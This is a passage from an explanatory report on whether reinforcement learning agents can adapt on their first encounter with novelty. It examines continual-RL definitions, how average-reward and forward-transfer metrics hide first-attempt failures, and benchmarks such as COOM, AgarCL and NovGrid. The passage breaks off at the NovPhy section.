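# Zero-shot adaptation and continual reinforcement learning: can an agent persevere through its first encounter with novelty?

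## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which programs learn to act by trial and error. The program, which researchers call an agent, receives a numerical reward when its actions go well and comes to favour actions that have earned reward before. After many attempts, sometimes millions, an agent can become very good under the conditions in which it practised. Under unfamiliar conditions, it may get only one attempt. Zero-shot adaptation is the ability to change behaviour during that first attempt. Continual reinforcement learning is the study of agents that never stop learning, and it covers a much longer period.

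Suppose a robot that carries parcels between offices was trained on hinged doors, which it opens by pushing on one side and driving through. A delivery takes it to a building whose only obvious entrance is a revolving door. The robot may push and drive as usual, and this may happen to get it through. It may bump into the next wing, back off, watch the door turn, and get through on the third try during the same delivery. It may fail, take the parcel back to the depot, and handle the door well after a week of failures. Or it may never get through, because nothing in it changes between visits or because the first attempt left it jammed between two wings with a broken wheel.

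A robot that works out how to get through the door on the first morning and one that needs a week will have nearly the same yearly success rate. At one delivery a day, seven failures still leave a rate of 98%. Those early failures matter if the first parcel was urgent, or if a failed attempt can wreck the robot.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each time step the environment is in some state, which includes the robot's position, the speed of its wheels and the angle of the door. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent may receive a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An episode is one delivery, which starts at the depot and ends at the handover or at a time limit. After each training episode, a reset puts the robot back at the depot with the parcel loaded and the door shut. A reset takes almost no effort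 in simulation, but at a real door somebody has to go and fetch the robot.

The usual aim is to maximise the expected return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for handing over the parcel adds about 0.37 to the return if it comes at the hundredth time step and about 0.14 at the two-hundredth, so faster delivery earns a higher return. Nothing that happens after the episode counts toward the return, so a robot that cracks the glass on its way in scores as well as a careful one unless the reward penalizes the damage. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, count this absolute boundary between episodes among the simplifying assumptions that make trained agents fragile.

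The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Most methods also assume that the transition and reward functions stay the same over time.

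A real robot rarely sees the full state. Its camera delivers an observation, perhaps of a pane of glass and a metal post, from which the robot can't tell how the door works. Researchers call this partial observability. It makes memory useful because the current image may not show that the glass slid sideways when the robot last pushed it. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) also treats the identity of the task as a hidden part of the state. Finding out what sort of door this is then becomes the same kind of problem as finding out any other hidden fact, provided the agent can represent that sort of door as a possibility.

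Deployment is the period when an agent does its job rather than trains for it. Balloch (2024) points out in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* that most deep-learning systems treat deployment as "test time", with learning turned off. In one of his examples, researchers found a strategy that beat KataGo, a strong Go program, in 14 of 15 games, and the program did not adjust to it. An agent with learning turned off can still react to what happens, but it does not learn from its defeats.

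### Zero-shot generalisation and zero-shot adaptation

Zero-shot generalisation is how well a fixed policy performs in environments absent from its training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it strictly: the agent trains on one collection of environments, and its score is the expected return in a different collection, from which it has received no training or data. In the Procgen suite of video games, for instance, an agent usually trains on 200 levels of a game and is tested on the full range of levels the generator can produce.

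Zero-shot adaptation means changing behaviour during the first encounter, through memory or updates to the agent's parameters. It overlaps with zero-shot generalisation, because Kirk and colleagues allow the policy to depend on the episode's history so far. A policy with fixed parameters and a memory can therefore adapt without limit before the episode ends. The robot whose usual push happens to work and the robot that needs three tries can earn the same zero-shot generalisation score, so distinguishing them requires examining their behaviour within the episode.

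Papers use both terms loosely, usually in ways that hide some earlier contact with the test environment. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describes a setting in which the agent must cope with "zero practice shots". Yet the methods called "zero-shot reinforcement learning" commonly infer the new objective from a large dataset already labelled with the new task's rewards. They are called "zero-shot" because no further training takes place. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that such methods are by design unsuited to zero-shot generalisation as usually understood, where the agent has no prior data on the task.

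Something similar happens with adaptation. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) tests agents on, among other problems, a grid of rooms with doors in unfamiliar places. Before the agent acts, it receives a short record, without rewards, of an exploratory policy moving through that same layout. For the delivery robot, this would be like receiving a log from someone who had already driven around the lobby. That may be sensible, but it gives the agent information about the new layout before it first meets the door.

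The strict ability still matters for agents that keep learning. Kirk and colleagues observe that an agent has to perform reasonably well from the moment of deployment, or it would not be safe to deploy it and let it learn. They also give a reason to prefer a fixed policy in high-stakes uses, where auditors may have to repeat their checks after every update. This second argument counts more against adapting through parameter updates than through memory, though memory can also lead a policy to behave in ways that no auditor saw.

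### Four meanings of "once"

To say that an agent must get something right "once" can mean at least four things, and they pose different problems.

A "first encounter" can refer to a single time step. If a robot's first push on a door knocks over a person on the far side, the robot had no feedback to adapt to before that push, so the outcome depended on what it had learned earlier and what its sensors showed.

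More often it refers to one episode. A delivery contains hundreds of time steps, and what the robot learns from an early push can guide a later one. From here on, a first encounter means the first episode in which an agent meets a given novelty.

Meta-reinforcement learning uses a still longer unit. It trains an agent across many tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one from the same distribution. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef that practises in many kitchens so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. They measure such agents over a "lifetime" of several episodes in the same task, but don't count returns from the first K episodes, which are free for exploration. K is called the "shot". Free episodes encourage risk-taking, which would be harmful when a door can jam the robot. Even with K at zero, an agent with a lifetime of ten episodes can still gain by sacrificing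 the first if what it learns improves the other nine. The measure depends entirely on the first encounter only when K is zero and the lifetime is a single episode.

The fourth meaning concerns a member of a population. Lehman and colleagues take biological evolution as their model of robustness. One of their examples is the zebra mussel, which reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks and spread through waters its ancestors had never lived in. As they describe it, evolution keeps producing varied organisms, and those that don't suit the conditions they meet die out. A company could imitate this by sending out a hundred robots with different habits. If three get through the door and the company copies them, the fleet has coped with its first encounter even though 97 robots failed theirs. This doesn't help a single robot with a single parcel unless earlier filtering left it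 with habits that also suit doors nobody had in mind.

### What counts as a novelty

Balloch defines a novelty as a sudden change, previously unseen and impossible to anticipate, that transforms the environment where the agent learned into a different one. This definition describes the environment but not what the agent was doing in it. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) study language-model agents that work through a computer's command line. They define a novelty as a change that breaks an assumption behind a successful strategy while the task stays the same. For example, an agent may save its results in a certain directory, assuming it can write there. Making the directory read-only defeats that plan but doesn't affect a plan that never writes to the directory.

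This report follows them in defining a novelty as a condition absent from the agent's training that invalidates an assumption its behaviour relies on. If a door handle is moved from the left edge to the right, a robot that reaches for the remembered position will miss it, while a robot that looks for the handle may carry on as before. The change is a novelty only for the first robot, so the difficulty of a novelty has to be stated relative to a particular agent.

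Not every change makes the task harder. Balloch sorts novelties by their effect on the best solution, and a door can illustrate each case. It may now need two keys instead of one, which lengthens the shortest route to the goal. It may need a different key, which leaves the length the same. Or it may need no key, in which case an agent that still fetches one wastes some time but gets in. An agent that fails to notice a new lock, however, cannot complete its delivery, and getting through a first encounter is mainly about changes of that sort.

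A further distinction is between a changed quantity and a new kind of thing. Kirk and colleagues divide the ways environments vary into those with a natural order, such as a friction coefficient or the number of objects in a room, and those without one, such as different modes of a game. An agent can interpolate or extrapolate along an ordered scale. For example, a robot trained on doors that need 20 to 40 newtons of force can push harder when it meets one that needs 50. No such scale leads from a hinged door to a revolving one. The robot has to keep moving with the wing, judge when to step out, and keep the parcel clear of the glass behind it, and it can't do these things just by pushing harder. In a middle case, familiar features appear in an unfamiliar combination, such as a heavy glass door when the robot has met heavy doors and glass doors only separately.

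Whether a change is one of quantity or kind also depends on the agent. If the door takes 200 newtons to open and the agent's motors can deliver only 100, the agent needs a different plan even though the door is just heavier.

### Perseverance and perseveration

After a failed push, the robot can persevere, perseverate or stop. Perseverance means continuing towards the goal by changing the approach, while perseveration means repeating an approach that has already failed. Singh and colleagues found that agents that adapted poorly more often repeated failed approaches and ended their attempts early. Agents that adapted better used what they had observed to diagnose the problem and then revise their plan.

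Some repetition is reasonable, because one failure may be bad luck. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a text puzzle in which one can calculate exactly when to give up on a familiar method. A key opens a locked chest four times out of five. In a share ν of cases, however, the lock has changed: the key never works, and another tool, a hammer, does. Every failure looks the same to the agent. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

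b(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ)

where 0.2 is the chance that the key fails by bad luck. If locks change 5% of the time, this probability rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. Suppose the agent has one try left. The hammer succeeds with probability b and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − b), so the hammer becomes the better bet once b passes about 0.44. The ideal agent tries the key twice and then reaches for the hammer. Where locks change 30% of the time, it switches after a single failure. Perseveration, though it always means repeating what has failed, becomes an error only at the point where the evidence favours something else.

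If a changed lock is novel in the strict sense, the agent assigns it no probability, so ν is zero and b(k) stays zero after any number of failures. The agent will keep turning the key forever, even though its calculation is correct. The agents in the puzzle were trained on a corpus that included changed locks, and the hammer lay beside the chest, so the calculation concerns a choice between two known options. At the revolving door, the robot must first suspect that its method is wrong for this door, and then find a second option that nobody has provided.

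### The question

What must be true of an agent for it to finish, or fail safely, on the first encounter with a novelty?

Finishing means completing the original task. Singh and colleagues call this "task-consistent recovery" and do not prescribe how to achieve it, so a robot that uses an unlocked side entrance succeeds as fully as one that learns to use the revolving door. The allowance for safe failure comes from Lehman and colleagues, who define robustness as the capacity "to succeed or at least fail gracefully" in situations nobody could foresee. For the robot, failing gracefully could mean backing out of the door with the parcel intact and reporting that it could not deliver it. The robot must avoid traps, which are states from which it can no longer reach its goal whatever it does, such as being stuck between two jammed wings of the door.

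No agent can pass every test of this kind. Kirk and colleagues note that it is easy to construct environments where generalisation is impossible without strong prior knowledge of them. For example, two doors might look and sound alike, but one opens when pushed and locks permanently when pulled, while the other does the reverse. Whichever action a robot tries first, it will fail on one of the doors and have no way to recover. Anyone answering the question therefore has to specify which novelties the answer covers. This is difficult for novelties nobody foresaw, which fall under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities to the possibilities because not all of them are known.

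## What continual reinforcement learning assumes

An agent that never stops learning should eventually learn to get through a revolving door, even if its first week there goes badly. Whether that week counts against it depends on how researchers define the problem, how they score agents, and how much practice their tests allow. The scoring and the tests are the main reasons that results don't show how the agent performed on its first delivery.

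### Agents that keep searching

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) starts from histories, where a history is the full sequence of actions and observations so far. The delivery robot's history might be a push, a slight turn of the door, another push, and then glass touching the bumper. An environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next observation. Because the function takes the whole history, the door's response can depend on anything that has happened before, and the agent has no guarantee of returning to an earlier situation. An agent is a function that takes a history and returns probabilities for the next action.

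On this account, an agent that adjusts its network's weights and an agent that only remembers what it saw are the same kind of object, since both use the past to choose an action. To determine whether either is learning, Abel and colleagues compare it with a set of base agents, called a basis, which the designer chooses. For a neural network of a given size, each possible setting of the weights could be one base agent. For the robot, the basis could be three habits: pushing the door, walking round with the turning wing, and waiting for the door to slide.

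A learning rule σ picks a base agent for every history h. The learning agent λ then does what the chosen base agent would do:

λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

If the rule picks "push" until a second wing hits the bumper and "walk round" after that, the robot changes habits in the middle of a delivery. Abel and colleagues treat this switching as a search through the basis. They prove that any agent in any environment can be described as searching through a basis, and that infinitely many bases allow this description. Since even a thermostat can be described this way, the important question is whether the search ends.

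An agent stops searching if, after at least one history that could occur, it behaves like a single base agent forever. A continual learning agent is one that switches among the base agents and never stops searching. To define a problem, Abel and colleagues add an environment, a set of agents the designer could build, and a performance function v that scores them. The problem belongs to continual reinforcement learning if and only if every agent with the top score never stops searching.

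One of their examples is a grid world that switches among ten versions with different walls and rewards. Each time step has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a switch, so a version lasts about 1,000 steps on average. The agent sees its position but not which version it is in, and each version has its own best policy. The base agents are policies that take the action with the highest estimated value but act at random 15% of the time. Performance is average reward. No base agent can be the best, nor can any agent that settles on one, because a policy that suits one version stops being the right one after a switch.

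Abel and colleagues ran this example with Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the return each action leads to. One agent used a constant step size of 0.1, so new experience always moved its estimates. The other shrank its step size to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept learning earned more reward, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising. But the grid has only ten versions, so an agent can have at most ten first encounters, and every later switch returns it to a version it has already seen.

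Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the choice of basis. If a designer counts a complete policy with a memory as one base agent, a robot running that policy has finished its search before it starts, even if it tries three ways through the door. If the basis contains only simple habits, the same robot can count as a continual learner. Abel and colleagues accept that changing the basis can turn a continual problem into an ordinary one, but they reply that limits on memory and computing leave designers little freedom in choosing it. The definition therefore covers adaptation to a first encounter through memory as well as through parameter updates.

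It also sets no deadline for adapting. A robot that switches habits as soon as it sees the revolving door and one that switches after a week can both be continual learners. Whether both are among the best agents depends on v.

### What changes, and what causes the change

Abel and colleagues leave open what about the world makes endless learning worthwhile. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) sorts the possibilities by scope and driver.

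Scope means the parts of the problem that vary over time. Replacing a hinged door with a revolving one changes the transition function. If the company starts deducting money for scratched glass, the reward function changes. A new lamp that throws glare into the camera changes how observations arise, and a broken gripper removes actions. In the most general version of the problem, all of these may vary at once, along with the sets of possible states and observations.

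The driver of a change is what causes it. A passive change happens whatever the agent does, such as when the landlord changes the door. An active change depends on the agent's actions, such as when a robot loosens the hinge by pushing the door every day. Khetarpal and colleagues also allow for hybrids of the two, and for a stationary case in which nothing changes on average.

They point out that if anything could change at any time in any way, there would be "no consistent signal to learn from". Researchers therefore assume limits on change. One common assumption is that change has a maximum speed, which suits a hinge that stiffens over months but rules out a new door overnight. Another is that the world stays fixed between sudden jumps. This allows the new door, but the robot learns during the stable period after the jump, and its first delivery comes right at the start of that period.

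Khetarpal and colleagues also cite a lower bound on the reward an agent loses while learning. In an environment whose states and actions share no structure, this loss must grow at least in proportion to √(SAT), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of time steps. They take this to mean that nobody can prove an agent will generalise to combinations of state and action it has not tried. A robot that gets through an unfamiliar door on the first morning is therefore relying either on luck or on some resemblance between the door and things it already knows.

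Scope and driver describe changes in the world, but an agent can encounter something for the first time without the world changing. The revolving door may have been there for forty years before the robot was sent to the building. The robot's assumption about doors still fails as badly as it would if the landlord had installed the revolving door that morning.

### How an average hides the first delivery

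Suppose the robot earns 1 for every time step on which it is doing its job and 0 while it is failing at a door. A new type of door replaces the old one every 100,000 steps, and the robot needs 500 steps of failure to learn each type. If a delivery takes 250 steps, the first two deliveries at each new type fail and the next 398 succeed. The average reward is

(100,000 − 500) / 100,000 = 99.5%

while the success rate on first deliveries to new doors is zero. A better robot might lose only 50 steps and get through during the first delivery every time. Its average is 99.95%. Less than half a percentage point separates a robot that fails every first encounter from one that passes them all.

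That half a point survives only because new doors keep arriving. If there are K types in total and each costs L steps, the average over T steps is

average reward = 1 − KL/T

Ten types at 500 steps each add up to 5,000 lost steps. The average is 99.5% after a million steps, 99.995% after 100 million, and exactly 100% in the limit. Any finite loss disappears from the average in the limit. In the grid world of Abel and colleagues, an agent could act badly for its first million steps and still be among the best agents, as long as it acted optimally afterwards and had done nothing irreversible.

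The definition also allows other scores, because Abel and colleagues let v be any bounded function of the history, the agent and the environment. They describe it as some statistic of future rewards and give both the average and the discounted sum as examples. Discounting gives a very different result if one starts counting when the new door appears. With γ = 0.99, a robot that earns nothing for the first 500 steps loses 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, of the best possible return. One could also score the long-run share of new door types that the robot handles on its first delivery, which would give the two robots above 0% and 100%.

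A score that covers only one delivery has a different problem, because nothing the robot does after the handover can affect it. If the designer's options include a robot that delivers the parcel perfectly and then repeats one fixed habit for ever, that robot is among the best even though it has stopped searching, so the problem no longer meets the definition. An endless series of first encounters can be a continual reinforcement learning problem, but a single delivery with nothing at stake afterwards can be one only if the designer's options exclude every top-scoring agent that stops searching.

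Averages have a second weakness, which Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) acknowledge in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, even though they argue strongly for continual learning. An average is informative only if the long run doesn't depend on where the agent starts, and irreversible failures and shutdowns break this condition. If a robot jams permanently, its average falls towards zero however long it worked before, so a robot that got through forty types of door ends up with the same average as one that jammed at the first. Behdin and colleagues recommend measures that require fewer assumptions, such as deviation regret, which evaluates an agent by the situations it actually encounters.

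### What the benchmarks measure

Most experiments put an agent through a finite sequence of tasks, with a fixed amount of practice on each. *Continual World*, a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks, allows a million steps per task. *COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) allows 200,000 steps per task and uses scenes built on the video game Doom, in which an agent might have to dodge lava, hide from enemies or deliver weapons. Its longest episodes last 2,500 steps, so the agent has time for at least 80 attempts at a task before the next one begins.

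Average performance is the success rate across the tasks in the sequence. Forgetting is the success rate on a task when practice on it ends, minus the success rate on the same task when the whole sequence ends. If an agent dodges lava 90% of the time when practice on that task ends and 40% of the time when the sequence ends, its forgetting is 0.5. A negative value means that practice on later tasks improved performance on an earlier one, which researchers call backward transfer.

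Forward transfer runs the other way, from earlier tasks to later ones. *Continual World* (2021) defines it for task i as

FTᵢ = (AUCᵢ − AUCᵢᵇ) / (1 − AUCᵢᵇ)

where AUCᵢ is the agent's success rate averaged over its whole period of practice on the task, and AUCᵢᵇ is the same figure for an agent that learned the task from scratch. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this comparison as the standard one and interprets it as learning efficiency during a task. The first attempt barely affects it. Suppose the agent from scratch averages 0.8. Turning the first 1,000 of a million steps from complete failure into complete success raises AUC by 0.001 and forward transfer by 0.005. An agent could gain as much by learning slightly faster in the middle of its practice.

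The results in *COOM* suggest that methods designed for such tests, where they outperform fine-tuning, do so by keeping old skills. Tomilin and colleagues compared several continual learning methods with fine-tuning, in which the agent carries on training on each new task. Averaged over five task sequences, PackNet, which sets aside part of the network for each task, cut forgetting from 0.53 to 0.01 and raised average performance from 0.40 to 0.74. But its forward transfer was 0.13, compared with 0.17 for fine-tuning, and none of the seven specialised methods with results on all five sequences beat fine-tuning on that measure.

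Some researchers do record performance before practice. *CORA* (2021) measures zero-shot forward transfer by comparing an agent's performance on a task before any training on it with that of a random agent. It uses this measure partly to save computing, since the measure doesn't require separate training runs on every task. Khetarpal and colleagues recommend testing, among other things, returns in unfamiliar environments. In *COOM*, Tomilin and colleagues test the agent every 1,000 steps on every task in the sequence, including those it hasn't yet practised, but their formulas for forgetting and forward transfer don't use those early scores.

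How unfamiliar the environment is to the agent's designers also matters. Learning algorithms have hyperparameters, settings such as the step size that designers choose in advance. In *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025) object that designers usually choose these settings by running the agent for its entire lifetime in the same environment where they will report its results. With Atari games, for example, they try each setting for 200 million frames and then report a score over the same number of frames. According to the paper's 2024 preprint, this leaves it unknown whether the agent would keep learning in a longer run. The practice also weakens evidence about first encounters, because even if the agent's weights are new to the task, its step size may have been chosen by testing copies of the agent there.

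### Where each assumption comes from

An agent that learns to use the revolving door over a week needs the door to stay or reappear. It also needs feedback, time and the ability to survive its mistakes. The table lists the source of each requirement.

| What the agent needs | Abel's definition | Long-run average reward | Benchmarks with task sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The condition lasts or returns | Not assumed | Otherwise it leaves no mark on the score | Assumed, for a set number of steps |
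| Feedback arrives | Reward must depend on actions and observations | Needed to compute the score | Assumed throughout practice |
| There is time to learn | No minimum | Unlimited, and any finite delay is free | 200,000 steps in *COOM*, a million in *Continual World* |
| Mistakes can be survived | Not assumed | Assumed, if the comparison is to be informative | Assumed, because episodes reset |

The definition requires something to carry over from the past. If experience with earlier doors gave no hint about the next one, a robot would gain nothing by switching habits, and some fixed policy might do as well as anything else. But what carries over could be very general. A robot that has learned to test a door gently before driving into it can use that lesson on a door it encounters only once.

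Feedback is more complicated, because the robot can learn little from reward during a first encounter. If it earns 1 at the handover and 0 before then, every reward in a failed delivery is 0, whatever the robot tried. It has to rely on what it observes, such as the glass shifting sideways when it pushes. Abel and colleagues allow for this, since a learning rule takes the entire history as input, not just the rewards.

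Behdin and colleagues make a stronger assumption. They limit their case to what they call measurable deployment, where a trustworthy reward signal remains available while the agent works. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner is surrounded by instruments in the factory but gets only sporadic feedback in a home. Without any reward, they write, "there is nothing to learn from". That claim is reasonable for improvement over months but too strong for a single delivery, where the robot already has the goal of getting inside and needs to find out how the door moves.

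The definition and the benchmarks differ most on survival. The formal model that Abel and colleagues use has no reset, and everything that happens to the agent stays in its history permanently. In an episodic benchmark, an agent that falls into lava starts again. Repeated falls don't stop it from learning, and may help it learn faster.

### The dispute over novelty

Lehman and colleagues criticise continual learning for focusing more on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones, than on robustness to novel situations. They know of no case in which continual learning or meta-learning has successfully dealt with many qualitatively new situations over a long deployment.

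This criticism largely fits the benchmarks. Two of the usual measures track what happens to skills after practice ends, and forward transfer mostly rewards fast practice. The criticism applies less well to the definition, which doesn't involve forgetting. Researchers often train an agent on each task once and then test how well it remembers them all, but an agent that has seen no sign of an old task coming back has no reason to stay good at it. Khetarpal and colleagues doubt that an agent should always retain its old skills. They also include efficient adaptation and quick recovery among the aims of the field, though recovery happens after a failure.

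The main reply to Lehman and colleagues is that continual learning assumes novelty. The big world hypothesis, proposed by Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton in 2024 and as presented by Behdin and colleagues, is that real environments are always more complex than anything an agent can represent. However much the agent trains, it will later meet things outside its experience, and no fixed policy available to it will be best for everything. It should therefore keep adjusting to whatever part of the world it is in.

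If the hypothesis is true, first encounters matter more. The loss KL/T approaches zero only if K, the number of new door types, stops growing. In a world that is always bigger than the agent, new types keep appearing. A robot that fails its first delivery at each new type will keep failing first deliveries for as long as it works, even if it masters every door by the end of the week.

Behdin and colleagues build on the hypothesis to argue that nearly all deployed agents with a usable reward signal should keep learning. They name four ways in which an agent's world changes after deployment. The agent's own actions alter what it encounters next, outside causes change the environment, people revise the agent's goals, and situations arise that its training did not contain. They call the last of these emergent novelty, which includes the door that had stood there for forty years. They argue that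 fixed policies cannot keep up with these changes, so performance decays until it drops below some threshold and companies retrain them.

They illustrate the benefits with two commercial systems. Cursor Tab suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect reactions to the current model and release an updated one every one and a half to two hours. One update led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Lyft began using continual reinforcement learning to match drivers with passengers in 2021, and the system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

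These are good results, but they are weak evidence that an agent can cope with something new the first time. If Cursor's requests arrive evenly through the day, between 25 and 33 million of them pass before the next update. A programmer who uses a library unfamiliar to the model gets a suggestion before the model has learned from anyone's reaction to its suggestions for that library. The next day's users benefit. This works because a bad suggestion causes only a moment's irritation, and because millions of other requests provide data to learn from. The delivery robot has one urgent parcel, so a mistake is more serious and there aren't millions of other attempts to learn from.

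Behdin and colleagues come close to conceding this. To the objection that agents trained beforehand may generalise well enough, they reply that such training is a worthwhile complement to continual learning. It gives the agent a good start and speeds up its early adaptation, but it cannot keep covering whatever the agent meets later. They therefore leave initial competence mainly to earlier training. They also raise the most serious difficulty for their own position, the "black swan", a rare and very costly event that the agent wrongly treats as impossible. An agent that learns only from reward has to experience such an event to learn about it.

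Some argue that fixed policies are safer because engineers can check them in advance. Advocates of continual reinforcement learning reply that a fixed policy will either degrade as the world changes or need people to step in, and that both carry risks. That is a fair point about a robot that has been deployed for more than a year. But when a delivery robot meets an unfamiliar door, continued learning can help only from the second push on, and only if the updates come quickly enough to affect the same delivery.

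### A test without resets

Most continual benchmarks switch tasks at times the experimenter has chosen. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgarCL, a platform based on the online game Agar.io and designed to change because of what the agent does. The agent controls a cell in a dish, eats pellets and smaller cells to gain mass, and tries not to let larger cells eat it. As the cell grows, it slows down and its view zooms out, so everything looks smaller. By the formula for speed, a cell with a mass of 1,000 moves at about a fifth of the speed of a new cell, which has a mass of 25. In the terms of Khetarpal and colleagues, the driver of this change is largely active.

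The game never resets. If a rival eats the agent, the agent returns as a small cell and the rival keeps the mass it gained, so mistakes have lasting effects.

Mohamed and colleagues first trained three widely used algorithms, DQN, PPO and SAC, on the full game, with eight computer-controlled opponents. After 160 million frames, none had learned to play effectively. Without a competent policy to freeze, they could not test whether continued learning helps. They made the game easier by making food more plentiful, and PPO then learned to play reasonably well. They froze copies of it after 32 million and 48 million steps. The frozen copies did well at first, but then their performance collapsed. With four opponents instead of eight, a frozen policy's performance did not collapse.

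The collapse supports the case for continual learning, with some reservations. PPO's performance also began to fall before 100 million frames when it could keep learning. Mohamed and colleagues added three techniques meant to preserve a network's ability to learn: Shrink and Perturb, ReDo and Continual Backpropagation. These prevented the decline and tended to raise average performance, though results varied widely between runs. None of the three led to strong play, and agents showed little sign of learning in the harder game, where food was scarcer. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the main obstacles are probably exploration and working out which early actions led to later rewards. If they are right, better protection against forgetting would not solve the problem.

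Their smaller test games are more relevant to the first encounter with novelty. In the simplest one, the agent only has to follow pellets along a square path. With regular resets, all three algorithms did about as well as a human player. The researchers then removed the resets, retuned the algorithms and replenished the pellets every 600 frames. According to the preprint of *The Cell Must Go On* (2025), no agent succeeded in any version of the path game. Agents that lost sight of the pellets struggled to find their way back. Adding memory to PPO did not consistently improve its performance.

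The result shows how much the resets had contributed. In the version that these agents mastered, each reset put them back on the path at the end of an episode, so they never had to learn to get there by themselves. Without the resets, they still had long training runs in which to learn to find the path again, so the result does not measure a first attempt.

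## Whether novelty benchmarks measure the first attempt

Another group of benchmarks replaces the long sequence of tasks with one unexpected change. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) requires an agent to do well only in the changed world, not on its earlier tasks too. This setup seems close to the problem of the robot at the revolving door, but the first attempt contributes little or nothing to most of the usual scores, which depend on what agents do after many attempts in the changed world.

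### The drop and the recovery

In a novelty experiment, the experimenter trains an agent until it does its task well, then changes something, such as which key opens a door, and leaves the change in place for the rest of the run. The agent's success rate typically drops suddenly, then climbs back towards its old level. Much of this work is called open-world learning, and the American defence research agency DARPA has sponsored a good deal of it through a programme called SAIL-ON.

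Suppose the delivery robot makes forty deliveries through hinged doors and then forty through a revolving one. It first encounters the revolving door on delivery 41. Each robot has only one first attempt, so the experimenter has to average over many robots to learn how often that attempt fails. From delivery 42 onwards, the plot shows how the robot performs after it has already tried the revolving door. After each failure the robot starts again at the depot with the parcel loaded and the glass intact, and it may have learned something from the failure.

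The plot also has only one value per delivery, so it doesn't show what happened during each one. A robot that backs out looks the same as one that jams between two wings, because the next delivery begins with a reset either way.

### What NovGrid measures

NovGrid adds sudden changes to MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent picks up keys and opens doors to reach a goal square. The experimenter chooses the episode when the change begins, and the software builds the changed grid at every reset from then on. The goal, the number of actions and the size of the observations stay the same.

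The software comes with eleven ready-made novelties. Some are object novelties, which change things in the grid, for example by locking a door that used to be open. The others are action novelties, which change what the agent's actions require or do. For example, the agent may have to give the pick-up command twice, or it may move at half speed while it carries something.

NovGrid and Balloch's thesis name three effects that a novelty can have on the best solution: a barrier lengthens it, a shortcut shortens it, and a delta leaves its length unchanged. If lava becomes safe to cross, an agent that keeps walking round it still reaches the goal, so its first encounter is a success. The same agent scores lower on a measure of eventual performance if it never finds the shorter route, and agents using some of the eleven exploration methods that Balloch tested never found it. An average over all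 three types mixes changes that an agent can ignore with changes that it can't, such as a new lock.

NovGrid has four measures, which differ in how much experience of the changed world an agent has before the score counts.

| Measure | What it records | Earlier attempts in the changed world |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | The trained agent's score without any adaptation, compared with a random agent's | None |
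| One-shot adaptive performance | The score after one full episode | One |
| Adaptive efficiency | The number of interactions before performance levels off | Many |
| Asymptotic adaptive performance | The final score, compared with a random agent's | Many |

None of the four measures shows how well an agent adapts during its first episode. Resilience comes closest, but the experimenter switches adaptation off to measure it. It therefore gives the expected first-attempt score for an agent that learns only between episodes, but leaves out the effect of any learning during the episode. One-shot adaptive performance includes learning, but it describes the second attempt.

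Balloch later redefined resilience as the gap between an agent's best score before the change and its unadapted score afterwards, so comparisons between publications need care. In a task where a random agent scores 0, an agent that scores 0.9 before the change and 0.3 after it has a resilience of 0.3 by the first definition and 0.6 by the second. A higher value is better under the first definition but worse under the second.

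To demonstrate the measures, Balloch and colleagues trained an agent with the PPO algorithm on a six-by-six grid with one door and two keys. After 500,000 steps, or nearly 2,000 episodes, they changed which key opened the door. The agent's resilience was 0.05, and its score after one episode in the changed grid was 0.22. Its score leveled off at 0.8 after about 300,000 more steps, or about 1,200 episodes at the average training length. The first episode takes up so little of the plot that, as Balloch and colleagues note, the one-shot result isn't visible on it.

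The agent could have succeeded on the first attempt, since the working key was in the same grid. But its network had no memory, and the grid looked the same after the old key failed, so the agent chose each action with the same probabilities as before. This design made the agent perseverate, which explains the low first score at least as well as the difficulty of the change does.

Measures of recovery speed are also incomplete because some agents never recover. In his experiments on exploration, Balloch calculates adaptive efficiency only from runs that converged both before and after the change. He separately reports how often the agents converged on the changed task. Without that figure, a method that recovers quickly in one run and never recovers in nine others could look better than one that recovers slowly every time.

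### People and programs in NovPhy

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of Angry Birds, a video game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. It combines eight novelties with five physical scenarios, such as rolling an object or making it fall, for a total of 40 combinations. The levels are designed so that every solution involves the novelty and the shot that worked before the change no longer works.

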